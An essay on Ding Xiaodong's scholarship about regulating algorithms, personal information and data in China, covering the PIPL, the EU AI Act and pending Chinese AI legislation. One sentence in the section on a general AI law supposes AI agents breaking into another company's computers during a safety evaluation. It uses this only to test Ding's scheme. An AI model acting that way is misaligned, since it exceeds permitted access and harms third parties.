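# Ding Xiaodong on the regulation of algorithms, personal information and data

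## Ding Xiaodong and the Chinese rules he writes about

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on the regulation of algorithms, personal information and data. He is a professor and doctoral supervisor at the law school of Renmin University of China in Beijing. He argues that the law should regulate algorithms and artificial intelligence according to how people use them, that individual control is not enough to protect personal information, and that rules of conduct for data matter more than ownership of it. Most of the law he discusses is recent. The main statute on personal information dates from 2021, and China still has no general law on AI.

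In March 2024, Renmin's Future Rule of Law Institute, a research centre for the law of digital technology, listed Ding as its deputy director when it posted the abstract of his article on AI-generated works, *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright* (2024). In the article, he follows his typical method of taking a legal institution apart, asking what each part is for, and keeping the parts that still serve a purpose.

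In his articles, Ding acknowledges public funding for this research from two 2022 projects, one of the Supreme People's Court on regulating algorithms and one of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The grants connect his work to questions that state bodies wanted studied, but holding them does not mean he helped draft legislation.

### The rules in force

*Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024) describes rules that are spread across many laws and focus on data. Credit scoring, Wang's main example, shows why data come first. The designer of a scoring system chooses what to predict (whether a borrower will repay), trains a model on records of online purchases and social networks, and gives each input a weight. A borrower who seldom goes online leaves few records, so the model may misjudge her regardless of her finances. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data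 Security Law of June 2021 already placed duties on companies that handle such records. Ding's work mostly concerns four texts that are later or more specific.

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) passed in August 2021 and took effect that November. It applies to companies and public bodies that process information about identifiable people. The first legal ground it lists for processing is consent, which the person must give voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge, and may later withdraw. Other grounds include performing a contract and fulfilling a legal duty. Whatever the ground, the processor must have a clear and reasonable purpose, do only what relates directly to it (purpose limitation) and collect no more information than it needs for that purpose (data minimisation). A torch app that copies its users' contact lists breaks both rules, even if every user has tapped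 "agree". Individuals can ask to see, copy, correct and delete their information, and Article 24 adds rules on automated decisions. For grave breaches, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, then issued the algorithm recommendation provisions with three other government departments on 31 December 2021. The provisions, which rank below a statute, took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover personalised feeds, search results, rankings and the systems that dispatch delivery riders. Providers must tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of the algorithm, offer a way to switch recommendations off, and let users choose or delete the tags attached to them. Providers may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. A service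 that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public must also file its algorithm with the regulator and assess its own security. Separate articles protect minors, the elderly, workers whose shifts or orders an algorithm assigns, and consumers.

A Chinese commentary, published in translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, praises the provisions for avoiding "one-size-fits-all" legislation, since duties rise with the risk of the service and change with the people it serves. The commentator, who supports the provisions, concedes that the filing system needs refinement. Wang is more critical. She finds the transparency principle inadequate and individuals' rights hard to safeguard, and recommends adding algorithm audits. Ding has written at length on a related question, which is how much an explanation of an algorithm helps the person who receives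 it.

Article 127 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, is a single sentence stating that where other laws contain provisions protecting data and online virtual property (such as items in a computer game), those provisions apply. The article is in the Code's chapter on civil rights, which gives some support to the view that data deserve protection in private law. However, it does not define a right or specify an owner. A company whose competitor has copied its database cannot win on Article 127 alone and must rely on another law, usually the law against unfair competition.

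The Party Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, went further in December 2022 with a policy document known as the Data Twenty (数据二十条) after its twenty points. It covers property rights in data, data trading, income distribution and security. It proposes three separate rights, to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products, and leaves aside who owns data outright. Under this scheme, a delivery platform could hold its order records and let an analytics firm process them, and the firm could sell the traffic forecasts it derived. The document guides ministries and local governments but is not legislation, and scholars dispute whether its property scheme is sound.

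### AI legislation in late 2026

None of these texts is a law on AI as such. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report of 4 November, confirmed that China still had no single national AI statute. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, told a press conference that the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang said it would also speed up work on separate rules for data, computing power and algorithms, and for important fields of application.

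Promises of this kind go back several years. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work toward drafting an AI law, according to *Forum* (2023) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In March 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws, promised more research on AI legislation. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (2026) that the subject was a global problem and called for a balance between regulating AI and safeguarding it. By July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, was referring to an "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

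The two official plans for the year, both published on 11 May, differ on how urgent AI legislation is. The State Council's plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists fifteen bills for further review and nineteen for a first reading, none of them on AI. It places AI among the preparatory projects, which the departments concerned are to research and draft and the legislature will take up as circumstances allow. The legislature's plan is the better guide to timing, because a bill normally needs three readings in the Standing Committee. A general AI law therefore looks unlikely before well into 2027. The committee did ratify an AI treaty on 6 November, the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to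 People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Some of the delay is deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China legislates field by field first and will write a unified law once conditions are ripe. He argues that short, quick rules have dealt with actual problems, that AI is used in such different industries that a single law risks being reduced to empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments can supply material for a later national statute. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in the state news agency Xinhua's magazine Liaowang, also presents local AI rules as exploratory steps toward future safety regulation.

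Zhi thinks some gaps should be filled without waiting. He would move the duties on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, and he considers rules on data property, trading and income the scarcest. In the same interview, Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, says an AI law should mainly provide a framework that sets out which values and interests the whole industry must consider, who decides which questions, and by what procedure. The two views are compatible, but Dai's framework law could come sooner than Zhi's unified law because it would leave most of the substance to later decisions.

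### How scholars take part in lawmaking

Interviews like these are one way Chinese legal scholars address the people who write the rules. Scholars' formal role is modest. Under the NPC Standing Committee's plan, Party committees lead legislative work, the congresses direct it, the government supports it, and other parties, including scholars, participate. But the plan also promises closer contact with the China Law Society, leading think tanks and research institutes so that lawmakers can use their research.

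Most of that research appears in journals. Song and Zhao (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, survey Chinese work on digital law from 2018 to 2023 and find that its topics followed the timing of legislation. While lawmakers were drafting the PIPL and compiling the Civil Code, scholars concentrated on privacy, personal information, platforms and algorithms. Song and Zhao also report complaints that the field neglects basic legal theory and produces academic bubbles, and they ask colleagues to think about judges as well as legislators. Journal editors also contribute to this pattern. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, writes that law journals lead the discussion and serve national strategy, among other contributions, and notes that critics call some of the work anti-intellectual or hypothetical.

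*中國人工智能立法* (June 2026), by Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the digital law institute at Zhejiang University, is a recent example of an article written with a statute in view. Sun separates what an AI system can do (能) from how well it can reason, explain and correct itself (智), and asks whether both suit the task (事) people give it. Speech transcription needs reliable performance and little judgement, while a system that helps a judge or a doctor must be able to explain its results, and someone must be accountable for them. He therefore proposes different principles for four groups of fields. In justice and education, human judgement should come before efficiency; in medicine, driving and military uses, a system should meet strict standards of both performance and judgement; in finance and public administration, audits and fair procedure should come first; in media and industry, efficiency may come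 first, within limits that protect copyright, truthfulness and labour. He concludes that the future AI law cannot regulate every field in the same way. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems by field and by their effect on rights without considering how mature their abilities are.

Commissioned and funded projects tie scholars to the state more directly. According to a list from Peking University Law School (2025), Yang Ming's major project on unfair competition online, funded by the National Social Science Fund, has to produce a monograph, a collection of papers and a research report by December 2029. According to the same list, the Ministry of Justice is funding Yan Tian to write an article on the rights of workers in new forms of employment by November 2027. Ding's two projects from 2022 were also publicly funded. Some professors also advise regulators. Xiong Bingwan,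 a colleague of Ding's at Renmin, sits on expert groups of the Cyberspace Administration and the Beijing government, according to his European Law Institute profile, *Bingwan Xiong*. Scholars have also written whole model statutes for AI, the latest of which is a Zhejiang University proposal that Caixin covered in October 2026.

It is hard to establish how much of this reaches the text of a law. Regulators seldom say which articles persuaded them, and the timing that Song and Zhao describe suggests that scholars follow the legislative agenda at least as often as they set it. A rule's resemblance to one of Ding's proposals is, by itself, weak evidence that he influenced it.

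### The question that joins his work

The rules in force use two techniques, often within one text. The first gives a person or company a right over the technology or the data it uses, and leaves them to exercise it. Under the PIPL a person can refuse consent or demand deletion, and under the algorithm provisions she can learn roughly how a recommendation system works. The Data Twenty would give companies rights to hold and market data. The second technique binds whoever runs the system, whether or not the affected person takes any step. Examples are purpose limitation, the ban on addictive models and the special rules for delivery riders.

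Ding writes about algorithms, personal information and data, and for each he asks whether the law should give people rights over a technology or regulate what others do with it.

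## Regulating algorithms and AI by how they are used

Ding argues that lawmakers cannot choose between rights and rules of conduct for algorithms until they know who uses a system, on whom and in what field. Ding (2022) sets out the argument for this approach, known as contextual regulation (场景化规制), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, the English version of his article 论算法的法律规制.

Ding starts from the claim that algorithms are not value-neutral. He describes them as decision-making mechanisms in which people and machines interact, and people bring their own aims to the interaction. For example, a lender that trains a program to predict repayment has decided to reward likely repayment and ignore need. Ding therefore thinks the law should regulate algorithms themselves, not only people who tamper with them. He examines the three tools lawyers usually propose: disclosure, data empowerment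 and rules against discrimination. He keeps all three but argues that each has problems when lawmakers apply it mechanically.

### Why the usual tools fail

Ding sees four difficulties with algorithm disclosure. It may be technically infeasible, leave readers no better informed, help users game the system, or infringe intellectual property. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思*, a critique of the transparency principle, describes cases that fit this list. The engineers who built AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, were amateur players and could not explain each move it made to beat the champions. Google once published the criteria by which its PageRank algorithm ordered search results. Low-quality and malicious sites used them to climb the rankings, so Google stopped disclosing the algorithm and secretly changed the parts it had published.

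Data empowerment fails in two opposite ways. Individuals find their rights hard to use, a problem Ding discusses at length in his work on personal information, and rights that go too far make it hard for big data and algorithms to function. Rarely used rights can still do this harm if the few people who use them have the strongest motive to distort the system. For example, a fraud-detection program loses much of its value if fraudsters can delete their records.

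Rules against discrimination also have limits. People discriminate without machines, so banning a biased program may return the decision to a biased loan officer. Ding also considers neutrality about status impossible. A lender can delete the column that records an applicant's sex, but her shopping history may still reveal it. A formula that treats everyone alike will still give lower scores to groups that start out poorer, so it will not by itself produce social equality.

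Ding attributes all these difficulties to neglect of context. In his view, an algorithm's legal character depends on who runs it, whom it affects and the field in which it operates. For example, suppose one program learns from records of past behaviour and gives each person a score from 0 to 100. A city welfare office uses it to choose which claimants to investigate, a lender uses it to approve loans, and a music service uses it to guess who will like a new song.

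A single disclosure rule for a welfare office, a lender and a music service would either be too weak for the welfare office or burden the music service for no good reason. Welfare claimants cannot take their case to another office, so the office should publish the grounds on which it investigates people and give reasons to everyone it selects, although it should probably keep the exact weights secret from fraudsters. A loan applicant can try another lender, but a refusal may mean she loses a home, so she needs to know which facts counted against her and whether they were correct. A regulator should also compare refusal rates between groups. Music listeners need little more than a button that turns recommendations off. Using age as an input would be suspect at the welfare office but may just be a fair way to guess taste at the music service.

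Ding therefore wants lawmakers to aim for accountable algorithms case by case, and to write specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination within that approach. This makes the law less predictable, because someone has to decide which features of a context matter. A company that sells the same program to all three customers may not know in advance which duties will apply.

### Article 24 and the right to an explanation

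Article 24 of the PIPL already varies its duties somewhat by use. In Prighter's English text of the law, whoever makes automated decisions must ensure transparency and fair results, and may not impose "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices or other terms of trade. Automated marketing must offer either an option not based on personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. A person whose rights and interests are significantly affected by a decision may demand an explanation and may reject a decision made by automated means alone. In the example above, the lender would almost certainly have to explain its decision, while the music service would only have to offer the opt-out.

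The article rests on a premise close to Ding's. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, it rejects the defence of "technology neutrality" that platforms had used, and makes them responsible for the results of their algorithms. It is much less clear what an explanation must contain. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), writing from inside a Shanghai district court, find that judges lack settled rules for reviewing explanations. They propose that a judge ask whether the decision had a significant impact, then whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, then whether it was detailed enough for the context, and finally what civil liability follows. Context matters in their test mainly when the judge decides how much detail is enough.

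Public bodies have the same duties by law. Xixin Wang's *China* (2026), a report on automated decisions by government, calls implementation the biggest challenge and finds no court case so far in which a citizen has sued over such a decision. The welfare claimant in the example therefore has no precedent to rely on, despite having the strongest claim to be given reasons.

Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, questions whether the law should address fully automated decisions through an individual right at all. EU law generally forbids such decisions, with exceptions. Wang Yuan reads the demand for a "human in the loop" as a duty on the processor to intervene, which makes it clearer who is responsible. Under the Chinese right of refusal, the affected person must make the request herself.

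Ding gives his own account of the right to an explanation in another 2022 article, on "trust-based automated decision-making" (基于信任的自动化决策), where he treats the right as procedural. A lender, for example, must receive a borrower's question, answer it and justify any refusal, but the content of the answer may vary, whereas a substantive right would entitle her to a fixed body of information about the model. This fits contextual regulation well, because the same procedure can apply across industries whose models have little in common. It also gives a basis for trust, since a person who cannot inspect a model may still have reason to rely on it if its operator has to answer to her. However, a lender could complete every step and still tell the borrower nothing useful.

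### Accountability afterwards or transparency beforehand

Shen, who teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, would rely much less on explanation of any kind. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose elements of an algorithm such as source code, inputs and outputs, and considers such disclosure usually neither feasible nor necessary. It can conflict with national security, public order or private rights. For example, terrorists could study a published algorithm for selecting airport passengers for extra checks. Even full disclosure may fail to reveal a fault. The code containing Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw, was public for two years before anyone found the flaw. Disclosure also cannot prove that an official applied the published rule in a particular case. Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom the COMPAS program rated as likely to reoffend,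 could have read all its code and still doubted that the published rule was applied in his case.

Shen therefore prefers to hold people liable after harm occurs, when conduct and consequences are easier to establish. Shen's model is American copyright law on file-sharing software. Courts at first considered whether the software used a central server, but by the Grokster case of 2005 they asked instead whether the company had contributed to its users' infringement. Shen draws a wider lesson from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who holds that lawyers should study how people use a technology and how that use shifts power between them, more than the technology itself.

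Shen and Ding are close on that point. They differ on disclosure, which Shen reduces to an auxiliary role and Ding wants to tailor to each use. Shen was not replying to Ding's article on algorithms. Shen cites only one work by Ding, a 2017 article on algorithms and discrimination that draws on American affirmative-action cases in education.

An Jincheng, also at China University of Political Science and Law, directly opposes Shen in *算法透明层次论* (2023), citing Shen for the view that transparency does little and that other tools can replace it. An replies that transparency has value apart from the evidence it produces. People need some understanding of a system to adapt to it, to choose rationally and to keep their dignity when it is used to judge them. A borrower who never learns why a bank refused her cannot improve her position. Exposure also disciplines those who control algorithms. After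 the press reported that the delivery platform Meituan was pressuring its riders with impossible delivery times, Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its image, even though a lawsuit would have struggled to satisfy the legal tests for liability.

Shen cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as proof that transparency cannot prevent an algorithm from failing, but An points out that the pilots' manual never mentioned the automatic anti-stall system that caused them. An's argument is stronger, because crashes caused by a system hidden from its users cannot show that transparency fails. The crashes also show a weakness in relying on liability alone, because no later judgment can restore what the victims lost.

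An also disputes that algorithms are technically impossible to explain. Many commercial models are simple enough to follow. For example, a music app can forecast trends with linear regression, and the method behind it is on the Chinese high-school syllabus. For more opaque models, engineers can change one input at a time, such as a credit-card applicant's income, and see whether the decision changes. This weakens the first two items on Ding's list of difficulties, at least for scoring and recommendation systems. An's argument applies less easily to large language models, which the article does not examine. An also concedes that methods applied after the fact only approximate the most complex models.

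An derives three grades of legal rule from this. Publishing source code and choosing transparent designs should be soft duties, which a company may decline if it explains why. Telling people that an algorithm is making the decision should be a hard duty, because it requires no difficult technology. If an agency used an algorithm to fine someone without telling her, she could have the fine annulled. If a company hid the risks of an automated system, it could face product liability, and punitive damages if it knew of those risks.

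An places the right to an explanation between these grades, under "neutral rules" that are strict about procedure and flexible about content. An cites Ding here, in one footnote, for the view that the right should be procedural, then adds the detail such a right needs. A company could not refuse to say who controls the algorithm and what effects it has, and would in principle have to answer questions about the individual case, such as "why did I get this result?" It could refuse to describe the whole model if it gave reasons within a set time. A lender that treated the procedure as a formality would break these rules. An presents the scheme as related to contextual analysis, since both reject all-or-nothing answers, but sorts duties by the value they serve and the technology they need, while Ding sorts them by user, person affected and field.

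The trust side of Ding's account meets a different objection, from Huang Weiwen's *算法信任的法律性质* (2025). Huang rejects the usual explanations of what people trust when they trust an algorithm. If trust were a feeling, a company could earn legal approval by hiding bad news. If it were a matter of good statistics, people would trust self-driving cars as soon as they were safer than human drivers, and Huang observes that they do not. The remaining explanation is that people trust the institutions that govern the algorithm. In describing this theory, Huang cites Ding for the point that rights over algorithms are procedural.

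Huang replies that institutions are a condition of trust, not part of it, much as sunlight is necessary for life while proteins are part of living things. Huang describes trust as a relationship in which the provider responds to the user's aims. The components of trust are the system's ability to serve those aims, its intention to do so and the user's means of knowing about both. The distinction between conditions and components matters in practice because Huang allows the law to adjust conditions to the situation but not to leave out a component. Contextual regulation could therefore change the form of an explanation, but not leave the user with no way to judge the system.

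This limits Ding's position more than it refutes it. Huang names Ding only in two footnotes and accepts that trust in algorithms needs legal institutions. Huang proposes that providers first offer users simple, direct evidence, and turn to experts, audits and public supervision where users cannot assess it. A procedural right to an explanation could give users that initial evidence.

### The critique of the EU AI Act

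Ding applied the contextual argument to AI in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), an article on the European Union's AI Act. He also translated the whole Act into Chinese (2024). The translation's note on the translator lists a first degree in electronics and communications engineering and later law doctorates from Peking University and Yale.

The Act covers risks to product safety and to fundamental rights, and sorts AI systems into four grades: prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. It adds special rules for generative AI and large models. Ding considers the classification partly reasonable but sees a tension within it. Engineers can usually test for a product risk, such as a faulty brake controller, before sale. A risk to rights is harder to certify in advance because it depends much more on who uses the system and what power they hold. He calls the grading unscientific and rigid, objects to the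 treatment of large models, and attributes both problems to the pursuit of uniform regulation.

The Act does look at use, and Sun Xiaoxia's complaint was that it sorts systems by field. That complaint is compatible with the charge of uniformity, because the Act considers a system's field when deciding whether it is high-risk, then applies common requirements to the systems in that grade. Ding would rely more on existing law in each industry, so that medical law would mainly govern a medical AI product and financial law would mainly govern a lending program.

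He would also shift the law's focus to deployers, who put AI to use, and to products that contain it. Providers, who develop and supply AI systems, would regulate themselves except where national security or major public safety is at stake. This makes sense because the provider of a general model cannot foresee every use, while the hospital or bank that adopts it knows its own patients or borrowers. But a deployer may be unable to find or repair a defect in a model it bought. If the law leaves the provider alone, the provider has less legal reason than the deployer to fix the defect, even though it is better able to.

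Ding also distinguishes companies from public authorities. For companies he favours tort law, under which the injured person sues for compensation after the harm. Customers can often leave a company, and competition and contracts restrain it to some degree, whereas a citizen cannot choose another tax office. Wang Yegang (2022) provides a basis for this liability in *个人信息处理者算法自动化决策致害的民事责任*, arguing that a company should answer for the damage because it chooses to decide by algorithm and controls the result, which makes the algorithm only its tool. Such claims are hard to prove, however. A rejected borrower may never learn that a program misjudged her, and the Meituan case suggests that real harm can still fail the legal tests. Tort law will therefore work for her only if she can also get an explanation, so Article 24 matters more to Ding's scheme than his preference for remedies after the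 fact would suggest.

### Contextual regulation and a general AI law

Many Chinese scholars share Ding's vocabulary but want a general statute. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, propose a law with general and specific parts, regulation that adjusts to context, and a clearly stated safety baseline, so that safety concerns do not spread to everything and hold back industry. *人工智能监管的路径选择* (2024), another study of the EU Act, also recommends combining rules that apply across all fields with rules for particular ones. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that China's scattered provisions leave gaps and cause duplicate supervision. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law to build trust, with principles that include grading by risk and fit to context.

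Contextual regulation has become widely accepted, partly because scholars use the term to mean different things. Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan's *算法技术的法律规制* (2024), a joint study by the Hangzhou Internet Court and China University of Political Science and Law, treats it as one of three lines of reform, alongside more specialised and more systematic governance. Ding treats it as the principle that organises the rest. A Chinese article translated by CSIS offers an alternative to contextual regulation, setting duties by the type and severity of the harm an algorithm causes. That scheme would treat equally serious harms by a bank and a ministry alike, while Ding would treat them differently.

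Ding does not oppose AI legislation as such, and a general law could be consistent with much of his view if it assigned responsibilities and left detailed duties to the rules for each field. The sharpest disagreement is over what developers should have to do under such a law. Wang Yi's complaint about gaps is strongest on this point, because rules written for banks, hospitals and ministries do not cover a system that none of them has adopted yet.

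Ding's scheme is harder to apply when harm begins at the developer before any deployment, for instance when AI agents break into another company's computers during a safety evaluation. There is no deployer or finished product to regulate, so the developer is left to regulate itself unless the exception for major public safety applies. If "major" refers to the damage done, a break-in that affects one company probably falls outside the exception, and the victim can only sue. If it refers to the system's capabilities, the exception applies and the state could demand safeguards before the test begins. But the law would then be regulating a technology for its capabilities, however it was used, which contextual regulation was supposed to avoid. Ding could reply that testing is itself a use and the developer is the user. That would preserve his principle but place on developers many of the duties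 he wanted to reserve for deployers.

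## Personal information and the limits of individual control

Ding approaches personal information much as he approaches algorithms, by asking who has power over whom. A bank or an online platform collects information about the same customers for years and knows far more than they do about where it goes. In *个人信息权利的反思与重塑* (2020), an article that rethinks personal information rights, he applies these rights only where one party has lasting and much greater power over information. The other party may then demand to be informed, to choose, and to see, correct or delete their information. People have no such rights against an equal, so a woman who tells a friend about her divorce cannot later demand a copy of what the friend remembers. Ding also excludes law enforcement that involves no continuing collection, such as a police officer taking a witness's name at an accident.

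Personal information protection differs from privacy in tort law, which gives a remedy for a particular intrusion or exposure. A newspaper violates a patient's privacy if it prints her diagnosis. She should also be able to correct wrong records that a hospital has kept about her for ten years, even though the hospital has exposed no secret. Personal information protection also differs from ownership, because she cannot stop everyone else from knowing facts about her. Ding (2018), in *Personal Data Protection*, gives three reasons for this protection, none of which requires a person to own the information: it makes the flow of information fairer and more effective, helps people develop an independent personality, and equips them to deal with risks.

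### What an exclusive right would do

Ding set out his case against individual control three years before the PIPL, in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (2018), an article on the difficulties of protecting personal information through private law. Chinese scholars were then debating whether to treat personal information under personality rights, property rights or a new, separate right. Ding found that all three positions assumed each person holds an exclusive right against everyone else.

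Ding thinks many of these scholars misread the foreign law they relied on. American statutes of the 1970s bound schools and federal agencies. The German census ruling, a standard authority for "informational self-determination", concerned collection by the state. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes. In each case the law restrains organisations that process information on a large scale, not ordinary people.

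Ding argues that an exclusive right over personal information would protect too much, because people constantly talk about others without asking them. Colleagues could not discuss a manager's bad temper unless the manager agreed, and few people agree to the spread of unflattering facts.

It would also protect too little, because in practice individuals would exercise it by accepting or refusing privacy notices. Ding cites a 2006 American study in which only 20 per cent of respondents said they read such notices most of the time. In another study, 4.5 per cent said they always did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American who read the notice of every website she visited would need 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks. These figures are old and American, but longer notices and more apps would strengthen the point.

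Ding accepts that plainer notices would help somewhat, but they would not solve the problem, because the risk often arises from a chain of events that nobody can foresee when giving consent. For example, a person shares some details with a small group. A company obtains them in the ordinary course of business, partly anonymises them and sells them on, and another company uses them to target her with sales calls. Each step may look harmless alone, which also makes a tort claim hard to win.

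He therefore recommended two other kinds of law. Consumer law would favour the weaker party and grant rights such as access and correction in particular settings. Consumer associations and public prosecutors could also sue on behalf of many people. Public law would require companies to assess risks in advance and to meet strict security duties when they hold sensitive or very large collections of data. The level of protection would depend on what people reasonably expect in each setting, since members of a close community share information more freely than strangers do.

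*个人信息的双重属性与行为主义规制* (2020), Ding's article on the "dual attributes" of personal information, extended this argument to constitutional theory. Ding rejects the view that personal information is the object of its own fundamental right, because it neglects the public value of circulation. He also rejects the opposite view, that free speech covers other people's use of personal information, because it neglects the interests behind the information. He proposes a right to have those interests protected, which the law would secure by limiting conduct in each context. *我国个人数据利用的互惠性信任机理* (2024), Xu Tianxi's study of trust in the use of personal data, cites this article for a scheme with light rules on collection, strict rules on processing, and even stricter rules on storage and disclosure.

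### What a personal record is worth

If people owned their information, they could in theory sell it and share in the profits. American scholars have proposed this since the 1990s, when the economist Kenneth Laudon imagined a national data market. Individuals would sell their data to banks, and the banks would pool the data and trade them on an exchange. In *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构* (2023), an article on the fair use of data, Ding concludes that the idea fails mainly because one person's record is worth almost nothing.

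Ding cites Financial Times figures that put general information about a person, such as age, sex and location, at $0.0005. Even a very detailed record usually sells for less than $1. At the lower price, a person would have to sell to 2,000 buyers to earn a dollar, so there is no reason to spend time bargaining. Companies set up as agents to trade for individuals, but he says none of them stayed in business. California and other states later treated personal information as something close to property and required notice and consent, but individuals still did not become active traders. Non-fungible tokens, which record title to a digital item on a blockchain, worked mainly for art and celebrity material that was already valuable.

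The low prices explain why people do not bargain, but people can lose more than their data sells for. A home address may sell for a fraction of a cent and still lead a stalker to someone's door. A sale can also affect people who are not party to it, since one person's genetic data may help identify her relatives.

Supporters of property rights could reply that individuals should bargain together. Ding discusses one such proposal, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's "data labour union", and objects that users mostly produce data unconsciously while shopping or amusing themselves, which is not labour in the usual sense. This objection is a reason to doubt that users have earned payment, but it does not show that a union would bargain badly, so Ding's argument from price is strongest against individual sales.

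The PIPL allows few such sales in any case. Some American telecoms companies charge less to customers who hand over more information. Ding notes, citing his 2022 comparative study of the PIPL, that this is generally lawful in the United States but would count as unlawful collection in the EU. He writes that in China, a company that offers a discount for information it does not need may break the law even if the customer explicitly consents.

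### A duty of care and loyalty

Ding would replace bargaining between an individual and a company with an information fiduciary duty, an idea he takes from Jack Balkin. Because the company knows so much more than the individual, it would have to handle her information carefully and in her interest, whatever she agreed to. For example, a budgeting app could use a customer's spending records to warn her about an overdraft, but could not sell her name to a high-interest lender just because its terms of service allowed it. Earlier writers used the duty mainly to prevent harm, but Ding also wants it to spread the benefits. The law would therefore allow a good deal of collection but require strict scrutiny of whether the processing benefits the individual.

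According to Ding, a draft of the PIPL included a duty of loyalty, but the final text refers to good faith instead. He considers the two connected "in a certain sense". The connection is rather loose, since a company can be entirely honest with its users while putting its own profits first, which a duty of loyalty would forbid.

The American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen challenged the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Ding replies in a footnote that such critics show the duty is insufficient but do not dispute that it is necessary. This is a fair reply to critics who only want further rules alongside the duty, which Ding also proposes. It does not answer the objection that a company cannot perform the duty at all.

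Xu Tianxi reports a version of that objection based on company law. Managers already owe duties to shareholders, who want higher returns, and cannot be equally loyal to the users whose data produce those returns. Xu Tianxi replies that managers' duties come from a contract, while the duty to users comes from mandatory data law and so prevails in a conflict. This reply works only to the extent that the statute imposes such a duty. Xu Tianxi finds much of it in the PIPL's general principles, including data minimisation, openness and security, but these principles concern care more than loyalty.

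The Chinese scholar Xing Huiqiang raises other difficulties, which Xu Tianxi also discusses. Xing argues that data shared by a company and its users cannot form a separate trust fund, and that a single record is worth too little to justify such heavy duties. These two objections do little damage to Ding's view, because he says the information duty is very different from a property trust. It is harder to answer Xing's objection that a shopping platform cannot be loyal to both buyers and sellers, because their interests conflict. Xu Tianxi replies that the platform only helps each side find the other and takes no part in their bargaining. But a platform that uses a buyer's history to show her a higher price has taken a side, and Xu Tianxi's own article lists this practice among the abuses of unequal power.

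### Who speaks for a billion users

Who should decide about the pooled data of millions of people is a separate question from what duty is owed to each person. Ding compares such data to a reservoir, which can generate electricity only while the water stays together. Each user has a tiny interest in the pooled data, and dividing the data among users would destroy most of its value. He proposes two ways to govern the pool.

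The first is to give users a say in the company's decisions. Ding takes the principle from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, but he doubts that direct voting would work. In 2012 Facebook invited its more than one billion users to vote on its data governance and privacy policy, and received some 500,000 votes. Ding concludes that most people have too little at stake to take part, and that a vote may attract a minority with extreme preferences and produce a result that suits only them. He therefore prefers indirect representation, with a proportion of seats among a company's decision-makers reserved for professionals who represent ordinary users.

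One vote is weak evidence, because the users who didn't vote may have been indifferent or may have expected the company to ignore them. Ding also leaves open who would choose the representatives under indirect representation. If the company appoints them, they may owe their seats to the people they are supposed to check. If users elect them, turnout is again a problem.

The second option is a public trust, which Ding draws from the American scholar Aziz Huq. The company would keep partial control of the data and could trade in them, while the state would own the data, have final authority and act against misuse. In one of Ding's more modest examples, New York City requires Uber and Lyft to report the times, routes and fares of their trips, and uses the data to deal with congestion and passenger safety. In another, Barcelona requires companies that collect location data to share them with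 a city platform.

Both cities obtained useful data by imposing a duty to share it, without owning it. State ownership is also hard to reconcile with Ding's wider argument that rules of conduct matter more than who owns the data. It would give the state, which already has great power over individuals, final control over their information. The examples support a narrower version of the proposal, in which a public body receives specified data for a specified purpose.

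### Training data and the minimisation rule

Ding argues that better AI depends heavily on training data and that AI could not develop without large-scale collection of personal information. If individuals could easily withhold their data, the pool might never form, and both they and the company would lose the benefits. He therefore thinks the law should avoid strict limits on collection and concentrate on forbidding misuse.

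The training Ding wants to allow conflicts with the PIPL's data minimisation rule. A translation app needs the sentence a user types to translate it, but doesn't need to keep the sentence to train its next model. The company could declare training a separate purpose and ask for consent. The rule would then do little to limit how much data it used, since more data usually improves a model and there is no obvious point at which it has enough. The rule therefore either prohibits much of the training Ding wants to allow or barely limits it.

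His argument is thus a criticism of the PIPL more than an interpretation of it. Two years earlier, Wang Liming and Ding (2021) had praised the new law in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* for setting out individuals' rights comprehensively and strengthening processors' duties. In the later article, Ding is noticeably less satisfied with the law's balance, though someone can welcome these rights and still think they should not determine whether data may be pooled.

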